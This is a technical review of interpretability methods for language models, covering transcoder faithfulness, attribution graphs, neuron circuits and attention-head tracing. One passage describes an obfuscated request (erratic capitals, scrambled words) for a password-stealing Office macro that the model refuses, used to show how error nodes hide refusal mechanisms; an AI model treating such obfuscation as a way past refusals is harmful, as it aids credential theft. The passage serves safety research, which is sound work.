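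Agreement on outputs is only weak evidence that a transcoder replacement computes them the way the original model does. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a transcoder replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model had the same most likely token as the original 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes that transcoder quality can't explain why a certain kind of circuit was missing from that model. But a replacement can produce the same token through a different computation, so the 98.7% agreement doesn't rule out that explanation.

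### How a transcoder can match outputs by different steps

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms put a list in the same order. Sparse autoencoders are less prone to this problem because they only describe activations the model has already computed. A transcoder has to compute the MLP's output itself, and may do so differently from the MLP.

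Olah's example is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and a transcoder trained on random inputs learned this solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this input and produces the whole output for it, and the three ordinary features shifted so that they no longer activate there. This lowers the sparsity penalty, because one feature is active instead of three, but the original function doesn't treat this input specially.

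The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. In the original function, raising the first number raises only the first output. In the transcoder, at the repeated input, it raises all three. Olah therefore tried adding a term to the training loss that penalizes the difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\left\| J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} \right\|_F^2$$

This removed the extra feature, though the three ordinary ones remained slightly wrong. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and notes that a transcoder can differ from the model only so much, because it has to match the model's real activations after every layer.

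### Perturbation tests

To test whether graphs predict what happens in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the features' influence on each other in the graph was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. Influence also predicted the effect on the model's output better than direct edges or activations did. Some of the agreement about features' effects on each other is probably automatic, since such interventions almost always confirm direct edges.

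A second test covered the local replacement model as a whole. The researchers applied the same perturbation to it and the original model at one token, then compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the changes became less accurate gradually, but their size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size errors arise because the normalization denominators are frozen and can't grow to offset a larger residual stream. They also froze attention patterns in both models, so the test leaves out any further disagreement that attention would cause. PLTs did about as well on direction. Their errors were smaller after one layer, but in the largest PLTs they then grew slightly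 faster.

The successful interventions in the case studies, such as the one that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento", were much less demanding than the tests that produced these results. They usually changed whole supernodes, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and used whichever range of layers gave the largest effect. Such an intervention can succeed when a graph correctly shows that "Texas" features promote "Austin" but is wrong about how strongly.

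Lindsey and colleagues write that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and that even for those prompts, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes can hide the part of the computation that a researcher most wants to see. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for an Office macro that steals passwords, written with erratic capitals and some scrambled words ("exfiltrates" becomes "EtEIaFTxLRS"). Haiku refuses, and features related to refusal are active just before its answer. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how the model recognized the request as harmful. The text is unlike most of the CLT's training data, which is probably why the reconstruction is poor. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where unusual prompts are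 very important.

When a graph lacks a feature for some step, it is also hard to tell whether the model skipped the step or the CLT failed to capture it. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for candidate rhyme words are sometimes active before it starts the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not plan every time, or the CLT may lack features for some of the words.

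Other concepts are present but divided too finely, a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and larger CLTs had narrower features. Splitting can also lead to feature absorption, in which a general feature is inactive in some cases because narrower features cover them. For example, a feature for US cities might exclude New York and Los Angeles. A smaller CLT might reduce the splitting, but it would capture less of the computation.

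Supernodes help with splitting on a single prompt, but they require manual work. Comparing prompts is harder, because two prompts that activate different "during" features may have graphs with no "during" node in common, even if the model does the same thing both times. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the amount of generalization they find across prompts as a lower bound.

A feature can also matter because it is off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question, and features for well-known people and familiar facts suppress them. Explaining why the model made up an answer requires knowing what turned the "can't answer" features off, but the graph includes only active features. Lindsey and colleagues got around this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin" and examining features that were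 active on either. This works if the researcher already has an idea of what to compare. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would turn on.

Such switching may be common. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied sparse autoencoders for two sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. These autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token (a TopK rule). Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off made up 73–84% of the squared change on average. A standard attribution graph assumes that the same features stay active, so it misses the ones that switch on.

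Li's alternative adds the predicted changes to every feature's score, then applies the TopK rule again. For one pair of layers, this reduced the median error in the predicted feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. But the alternative predicted changes in the model's preference between verb forms less accurately than the standard graph did, because the switching features implied a larger change than occurred in the model. Some of the switching may therefore come from the autoencoder's sharp cutoff rather than the model. With an ordinary ReLU, which has no jump, features that crossed zero made up only 5% of the change. Li didn't test transcoders, though many also have a sharp cutoff.

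### Chains of steps that collapse into one

CLTs shorten paths by design, and this can remove real steps. In the PLT graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in a chain. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model has this chain, the CLT does not faithfully represent the model.

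Nobody knows for certain what the original model does in this example. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, instead uses a toy network with a known circuit. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer checks for differences and the second combines the results:

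$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e and h are 1, the other two are 0, and the output i is 1. If c and d are equal, only e is nonzero and i is 0.

A CLT trained on this network reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. A graph based on this CLT would go straight from the inputs to the answer, but the real network no longer produces the answer when its second-layer neuron is removed. PLTs trained on the same network kept the two steps separate.

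The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, which grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. Suppose a feature writes to one layer and the quantity inside the tanh is 2, which gives a penalty of 0.964. If the feature also writes an equally long vector to a second layer, the quantity grows by a factor of √2 to 2.83, and the penalty rises by 0.029 to 0.993. Activating a separate feature of the same strength in the second layer would add another 0.964. Writing the later result from the early feature therefore adds about 1/30 as much penalty as computing it where the model does. Penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately would remove some of this advantage.

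The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is easy to learn. In a language model, a shallow imitation of a deep computation might need so many extra features that the penalty would rule it out. Still, some evidence suggests that shallow imitation may occur in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features per token as later layers, while similarly trained PLTs had roughly equal numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, but in PLT graphs it built up steadily with depth.

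The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" from the words before it. In the PLT graph, the prediction depends partly on features that promote present-tense verbs. These features also activated on 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The CLT graph has no equivalent features and looks like pure memorization. The suppression result favours the PLT explanation because it shows that these features can affect the verb form, but nobody has an independent description of the circuit to check either graph against.

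### A replication on a known circuit

GPT-2 small's method for choosing a later year is one of the few with such a description. Earlier research had found MLP neurons that suppress years before the one in the prompt and promote years after it. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on the same model and built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The CLT averaged 79 active features and had a token accuracy of 59%, similar to the results for 18L.

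The graph contained relevant features, and the researchers found them without the laborious experiments of the original study. But the features differed from the known neurons. The one with the strongest effect on the answer "18" promoted years above 12, especially above 60, almost regardless of the year in the prompt. It could promote 62 even when the prompt's year was 1790. Other features were very narrow. One contributed only when the prompt's year was between 06 and 14, and another only when it was 11. Another feature unexpectedly promoted even years after odd ones. In ordinary text, it activates before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons".

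The narrow features resemble entries in a lookup table, which fits the worry that CLTs replace a general computation with special cases. However, Goodfire selected its features using a single prompt with the year 1711, which favours features specific to 11. Using prompts with many different years might have produced a cleaner circuit. Several features also activated on text that didn't match their measured effect on the output, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

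### Interventions and per-layer transcoders

Lindsey and colleagues respond to such doubts by treating graphs as hypotheses to test in the original model. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, and they give most weight to effects on the model's output, which don't depend on how well the CLT describes later layers. But an intervention tests only the steps that someone has already found, and it often has to set features to a negative multiple of their normal value. Ablating one feature at a time usually reveals little. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), most CLT features had no effect when ablated individually. On average, about 185 did in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B.

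Another response is to go back to PLTs, which can't skip layers, but Olah's example shows that they can be unfaithful too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this in 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features are close copies of individual MLP neurons, with nearly the same reading and writing directions. These "neuron features" make up around half or more of all feature activations in late layers.

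The copies also account for most of the measured faithfulness. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone also reached 0.3, while the other features together reached only 0.05. The other features were also less reproducible. When the researchers trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starting weights, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those were neuron features. In preliminary results for two CLTs, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron.

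This is the most direct evidence so far that much of a transcoder's dictionary doesn't correspond to steps in the MLP. It covers only small changes around each input, because Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't compare the effects of larger interventions. Comparing Jacobians may also favour copies of neurons, since the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons. Olah expects superposition to add small terms to this Jacobian that a good transcoder should ignore, so even a faithful transcoder might score well below 1.

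### Tracing neurons instead

If the most faithful features are copies of neurons, one could use the neurons themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained a single matrix to correct their combined output. This replacement matched the original model's predictions more closely than a transcoder did, although it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. Transcoders were much better than neurons at picking out specific concepts. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, while for neurons this almost never happened.

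Arora and colleagues, from the research lab Transluce and Stanford University, made the case for neurons with the roughly 200-neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement. They measured how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ preserves when everything outside it has its average value:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node ablated. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 0 with every node ablated and 3.6 for the circuit, the score is 0.9. When the researchers instead ablated the circuit of 200 neurons and left the rest of the model intact, the score fell close to 0, as it should. This "faithfulness" score measures preserved behaviour, but the neurons are the model's own, so there is no learned replacement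 that could compute the answer differently.

Some individual neurons have clear roles. Arora and colleagues used their method to link one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to saying a capital. They then varied the neuron's strength on 50 questions about state capitals, and in most cases they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This supports the idea that the model first finds the state and then its capital, and the experiment required no transcoder.

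Neuron graphs also have no error nodes, but they are still large. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons for subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to preserve more than 80% of the behaviour. They also had to exclude 12 neurons by hand from the state-capital circuits. Like Ameisen and colleagues, they freeze the attention patterns when they compute attributions, so neuron graphs don't explain why a head attends to one token and not another either.

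## Tracing why attention heads attend where they do

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for this prompt and found strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally". These edges don't explain why the model attended to that token rather than another. The reason is probably induction, in which an attention head finds the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one and copies it. "Sally" followed the first "Aunt", so it is a good guess after the second. Earlier methods had explained induction in small attention-only models, but this graph doesn't show it because the attention patterns are taken as given.

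The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues searched manually and found three "correct answer" features that are active on the right option, and interventions showed that these are crucial. They could only guess how the features attract attention. The model might also label "B" and "1945" as belonging together and attend directly to "B". They write that on many prompts, frozen attention makes their graphs essentially useless.

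Researchers still freeze attention patterns because this makes the edges exact. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, freezes them using the circuit-tracer library. Unfreezing them would solve only part of the problem, because researchers would also have to find out which heads carried an edge, and a single head may not be the right unit to study.

### Chains of heads

The number of routes that make up an edge in a transcoder graph grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so a route has 13 options in each layer (any of the heads or the residual connection). That gives 169 routes across two layers and 371,293 across five, even without counting the token positions at which the routes could stop. The backward pass that computes the edge gives only the total over all routes, not the contribution of each head.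 Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem, because their features can also be many layers apart.

### Attention superposition

In attention superposition, a model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads, so no single head shows all of it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) looked for this in small one-layer transformers. The training data consisted of random tokens plus some skip-trigrams, patterns in which the current token and some earlier token together determine the next one. For example, when a 0 appears somewhere earlier, the next token might be 4 after a 1 and 5 after a 2. One head can't learn both patterns by attending to the 0, because its OV circuit copies the same information from the 0 whether the current token is 1 or 2. When there were more conflicting patterns than heads, the model spread each pattern over at least two heads.

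Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) raised doubts about this example. It describes how two heads can handle a large number of these patterns without error. One head always attends to the current token and promotes the answer that would be right if a 0 had occurred. If there is a 0, the other head attends to it and contributes nothing. If there isn't, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output. Together the heads compute an ordinary if-then rule, although trained models mix the two roles across both heads. A computation that looks like superposition may therefore just be an algorithm that researchers haven't understood yet.

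*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposes a different task, in which the answer depends on two earlier tokens and the current token is always 0. One of the model's two heads learned to attend to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1, and the other learned the reverse order. After "3 … 4 0", one head promotes several answers that involve a 3 and the other promotes several that involve a 4, so only the answer for the pair gets support from both. But a single head can also solve this task if its queries and keys have at least four dimensions.

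The toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) looks more like ordinary superposition. The researchers generated five random heads with sparse attention patterns and sparse OV circuits, then trained a model with only two heads to reproduce their combined effect. This model arranged the five heads' behaviours in a geometry much like that of features in superposition. When the OV circuits were dense, the signs of superposition mostly disappeared.

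The evidence for attention superposition in real models is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders, which imitate an attention layer with learned features, on an 18-layer model. Each feature could use a mixture of the model's heads. When they limited each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same reconstruction error, and the features were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate support for attention superposition. Some of the difference is expected anyway, because a more flexible feature can fit more data. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) also suspect that attention superposition exists but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

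### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain attention scores. A score is a product of two residual-stream vectors with the matrix $W_{QK}$ in between. If a sparse autoencoder describes the stream at position $i$ as

$$x_i = b + \sum_m f_m(x_i)\, d_m + \varepsilon_i$$

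where $\varepsilon_i$ is the reconstruction error, one can substitute this into the score and multiply out:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\; d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n \;+\; (\text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon)$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features, with feature $m$ at the query position $i$ and feature $n$ at the key position $j$, and is called the pair's QK attribution. All the terms, including those with a bias or an error, add up exactly to the score. The factor $d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n$ is the same for every prompt, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses it to describe how strongly two features would interact if both were active.

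In another prompt from Kamath and colleagues, Aunt Sally becomes Aunt Mary Sue. The text now ends with "Aunt Mary", and Haiku completes it with "Sue". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two features are active on the second "Mary" and two on "Sue", with the activations in brackets:

| On the second "Mary" | "Token after 'Mary'" (4) on "Sue" | "Name of aunt/uncle" (1) on "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
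| "Name of aunt/uncle" (3) | 3 × 4 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 |

The four pairs contribute 7.2 to the score. If the bias at the query position adds 0.8 by interacting with features on "Sue", the score is 8. In Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern of two strong matches and weak cross terms. The head seems to make two separate comparisons, one for what follows "Mary" and one for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues also found interactions between the query bias and general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

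The formula needs adjusting for some models. Normalization before the attention layer has to be approximated as linear, and rotary position encoding adds positional information that isn't recorded in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues expect the approach to work for all common kinds of attention.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

QK attributions explain individual heads, but a researcher also needs to know which heads are worth explaining. Kamath and colleagues therefore compute head loadings, which measure how much each head contributed to an edge. To keep the number of possible routes through heads from exploding, they use checkpointing, which puts nodes at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer, and only that layer's heads can contribute to it. For example, a chain of heads in three layers becomes three edges with features in between.

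They tried three kinds of node. With two of them, multi-token transcoders and autoencoders trained on attention outputs, reconstruction errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. They settled on the third, autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer, and used gradients to measure the influence of one layer's features on the next. This method loses the linear edges that transcoders provide, so an attribution through an MLP may not generalize even to slightly different prompts.

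The edge between features in adjacent layers has a part that goes through the residual connection, a part that goes through the MLP, and a part that goes through attention. The attention part is

$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\right) A^{h}_{p_t p_s}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their decoder vectors, and $A^{h}_{p_t p_s}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from the target's position to the source's. Each term of the sum is the loading of one head. Suppose the activations are 2 and 3. A head with an OV factor of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4. Another with a factor of 1 and an attention weight of 0.05 has a loading of 0.3. The second head would move the information more strongly if it attended there, but it hardly does, so the QK attributions to look at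 are those of the first.

### Names, opposites and correct answers

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this method reveals two steps. Early in the prompt, heads attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it. Their attention scores come mostly from "first name" features on "Sally" interacting with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." These heads write a "last token was Aunt" feature onto "Sally". Later, a small set of heads attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". These heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

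To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues changed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only where the selected heads compute their attention scores, leaving the information available for copying unchanged. Removing the features there stopped the induction completely, and the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the features matter through attention, an effect that an ordinary intervention on the residual stream couldn't have separated from their other effects. Stopping the induction required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect this is because heads in later layers start attending when earlier ones stop, as with the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

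Luger and colleagues found a clear case in poetry of induction that depends on the meaning of the tokens and not only on their identity. A head attends from "gleam" at the end of one line to the line break after "dream". The strongest feature pair in the attention score is "-ea sound at line end" at the query and "newline after an 'ee' sound" at the key, so the head matches the words by sound. The OV circuit then promotes a line break, as it would in literal copying.

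QK attributions also helped explain how Haiku completes the French prompt for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". The original graph contained edges from "small" to "large" but did not show what caused the reversal. Kamath and colleagues traced these edges to a limited set of heads whose scores depend on "opposite" features at the query and "adjective" features at the key. Suppressing the "opposite" features in the queries made the model begin to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

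For the question about World War II, the heads that carry information about "B" attend to "correct answer" features. Part of this attention comes from the query bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, but they do so more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and added them to those of A or C. This changed the model's answer, so the features help select it. The graph also links the "correct answer" features to others that represent 1945 as the end of the war and the question's topic. But error nodes hide how information from the question reaches the option, so it remains unclear how the model recognizes the right year.

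### Concordance and discordance heads

Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

The "Yes" came from "correct answer" features, which received input from a "plausible properties of things" feature. The "No" came from features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a "discordant statements" feature. One step further back, both traces led to fairly generic features on the word "banana", many of them related to nouns. These features differed somewhat between the prompts, but this did not explain the opposite answers. The important difference was in the attention heads that carried the edges. Kamath and colleagues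 call these concordance heads in the yellow case and discordance heads in the red case.

The concordance and discordance heads both compare the colour at the query position with "banana" at the key position. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and the pair of "red" and "banana" features does the reverse. When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV circuit turns features of the noun into "plausible property" features, while a discordance head's OV circuit turns them into "discordant statement" features. The comparison therefore takes place in the computation of the attention scores, which a graph with frozen attention patterns leaves out.

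In the yellow prompt, the researchers added a "red" feature to the queries of these heads and suppressed a "yellow" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No", even when the intervention was moderate. Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head could also flip the answer, and scaling several heads strengthened the effect. Flipping "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads required larger changes than flipping "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads. One possible reason is that several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement and all have to agree, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

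The same heads seem to check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when the 5 is replaced with a 6. From "23", the concordance heads attend more to the second number when the sum is correct, and the discordance heads attend more to it when the sum is wrong. The relevant query features respond to numbers separated by intervals of 5, so the model appears to use a property of the sum without first calculating the sum. Kamath and colleagues report interventions only for the banana prompt, so the arithmetic case is more tentative. However, the weights support the general idea without relying on any learned features. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. Roughly, similar content at the two positions raises the score when the eigenvalues are positive and lowers it when they are negative.

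### Competition between positions

A QK attribution explains a score, but the softmax turns scores into attention by comparing them. In the "Mary Sue" example, "Sue" had a score of 8. If the only other token with a high score has a 6, "Sue" gets about 88% of the attention. If that token has a 9, "Sue" gets about 27%, even though the attributions for its score are the same. Explaining why a head attended to one token may therefore require explaining why it didn't attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues can compute the attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they still have to look by hand for the other tokens that matter. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B" simply by giving A a higher score, and Luger and colleagues note that studying one pair of tokens at a time would never reveal this.

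The number of terms is another difficulty. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, one head's score includes 10,000 feature pairs, before counting the terms that involve biases and errors. Researchers can sort the pairs by size or add up the terms that involve a given feature, but a score made of many small terms would still be hard to explain.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid the long list by starting from a property that they choose in advance. They collect queries $q$ together with two kinds of key, one that matches the query in this property and one that doesn't, while keeping everything else the same. They then average the products of queries and keys and subtract:

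$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\!\left[q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\!\left[q\,k^\top \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

Subtracting one average from the other cancels what they have in common and leaves a matrix that contains the interaction due to the property. A singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a weighted sum of rank-one pieces, then gives the directions that represent the property in the queries and in the keys. The number of large weights shows how many dimensions the property takes up.

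In tests on single attention heads trained to find an item by two hidden properties, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for both properties as long as they fitted comfortably into the head. Swapping two keys' coordinates in the recovered directions moved all the attention from the original item to the other one, while swapping them in random directions had a much smaller effect. When the properties together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head compressed them into overlapping directions. So superposition can also occur inside a single head, and when it does, the method no longer separates the properties cleanly.

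In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, Lee and colleagues went on to find directions that represent categories of objects and directions that represent which items in a text belong together. They can calculate how much each set of directions contributes to a score and how much remains unexplained. The resulting explanation is much shorter than a list of thousands of feature pairs. But this method can only find properties that someone thought to test, whereas QK attributions can reveal unexpected ones, like those in the banana example.

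### Making the model's attention sparser

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) change the model so that there is less attention to explain. They add gates that can completely switch off individual connections between tokens, and train the model to use as few connections as possible while keeping its prediction loss close to the original. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44%. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, whose original loss was 2.25.

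The circuits for particular tasks also became smaller, with up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. When the task was to copy a sequence of letters, the remaining heads in GPT-2 had the typical pattern of induction heads. In graphs built with cross-layer transcoders, fewer heads contributed to each edge, so it was easier to tell which of them mattered. However, these results explain the retrained model. A similar loss doesn't guarantee that the original model did the task in the same way, especially since the training rewards the model for using less attention. Draye and colleagues' method is therefore more useful for producing models that are easier to explain than for explaining existing ones.

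### What a head does on other texts

Even a complete explanation of a head's attention on one prompt may be misleading about what the head does on others. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool that shows a head's attention across a large dataset and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens. They used it on a head in Haiku already known to help measure the length of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. They found that it also connects the parts of long words that the tokenizer has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the parts of years, such as "1" and "776". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, so this head is probably polysemantic.

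The attributions for the years showed a feature for "1" at the key and a feature for the other three digits at the query. When the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit the attributions gave no reason to expect. An attribution describes which features produced a score on one example, so it can be correct for that example without predicting how the head will behave on others.

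By contrast, Luger and colleagues think the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions has one general behaviour. It also attends to the relevant label when the model classifies the sentiment of a sentence, and to relevant content in dialogues between two speakers. Different features are active each time, but the head's key weights map the "correct answer" feature close to other features for relevant content, even though these features are nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they have looked at only a handful of examples and can't yet describe the behaviour precisely enough to test it.

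A third head attends to things that don't belong. In 98% of 185 sentences that list five cities as being in one country when one is not, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. This happens because of the head's query and key weights. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.17), but the weights turn this into −0.47, compared with 0.01 for foreign cities. On ordinary text the pattern is much less clear, and Luger and colleagues believe they have found only part of what the head does with places.

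Some of these tools are available for open models. Anthropic has released the HeadVis interface and a demonstration that covers all heads of Gemma 3 1B, but users have to supply the software that computes attributions for their own model. Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen 3 1.7B, which contain learned attention nodes, also include QK tracing. According to Lin and colleagues, the tracing lists the individual features and feature pairs that contributed most to a selected node's attention.

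## Learned units for whole attention layers

QK attributions and head loadings describe the model's own heads, and one head may do several unrelated things. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) gives the example of heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also produce acronyms and copy text. Transcoders deal with the same problem in MLPs by replacing neurons with learned features. Attention layers are harder to replace in this way because a unit has to describe both what information moves and where it moves.

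### Autoencoders on attention outputs

The simplest method is to train a sparse autoencoder on what an attention layer's heads produce. In their 2024 study of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues placed the results of a layer's heads side by side in one long vector, before the matrix $W_O$ maps them to the residual stream, and trained the autoencoder on that vector. The loss is the usual one, and a unit is a direction in the long vector. If the encoder reads the direction $u_h$ in the part that belongs to head $h$, the feature's input at position $i$ is

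$$\sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; u_h^\top W^h_V\, x_j$$

plus a bias, so researchers can split it into contributions from each head and each earlier token. With made-up numbers, a feature with an input of 4 might get 2.5 from one head's attention to "Sally" and 1.5 from another's. Kissane and colleagues did find features that several heads produce together, which fits the idea of attention superposition.

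Jermyn and colleagues trained autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and added the features to graphs based on cross-layer transcoders. This gives each step through attention its own node, with a specific layer and position and a set of example texts. The graphs became easier to read, but less so than the researchers had expected, because the new features often resembled those already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. The examples also show only the token that receives the information, and the attention heads that contribute to a feature vary from prompt to prompt.

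The same team looked for attention behaviours that span layers. They trained one autoencoder on the value vectors (the information that heads can move) of the two layers with the clearest induction heads. This joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. This is fairly strong evidence that the two layers share some computation, which a single-layer method would describe twice.

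### Sparse dictionaries for queries and keys

Autoencoders on attention outputs don't explain why a head attends to one token and not another. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried to learn features for the attention pattern itself, with a method they call QK diagonalization. One encoder turns a head's queries into features and another does the same for its keys. Each query feature interacts with only one key feature, so the reconstructed score is

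$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_m f_m(q_i)\, g_m(k_j)$$

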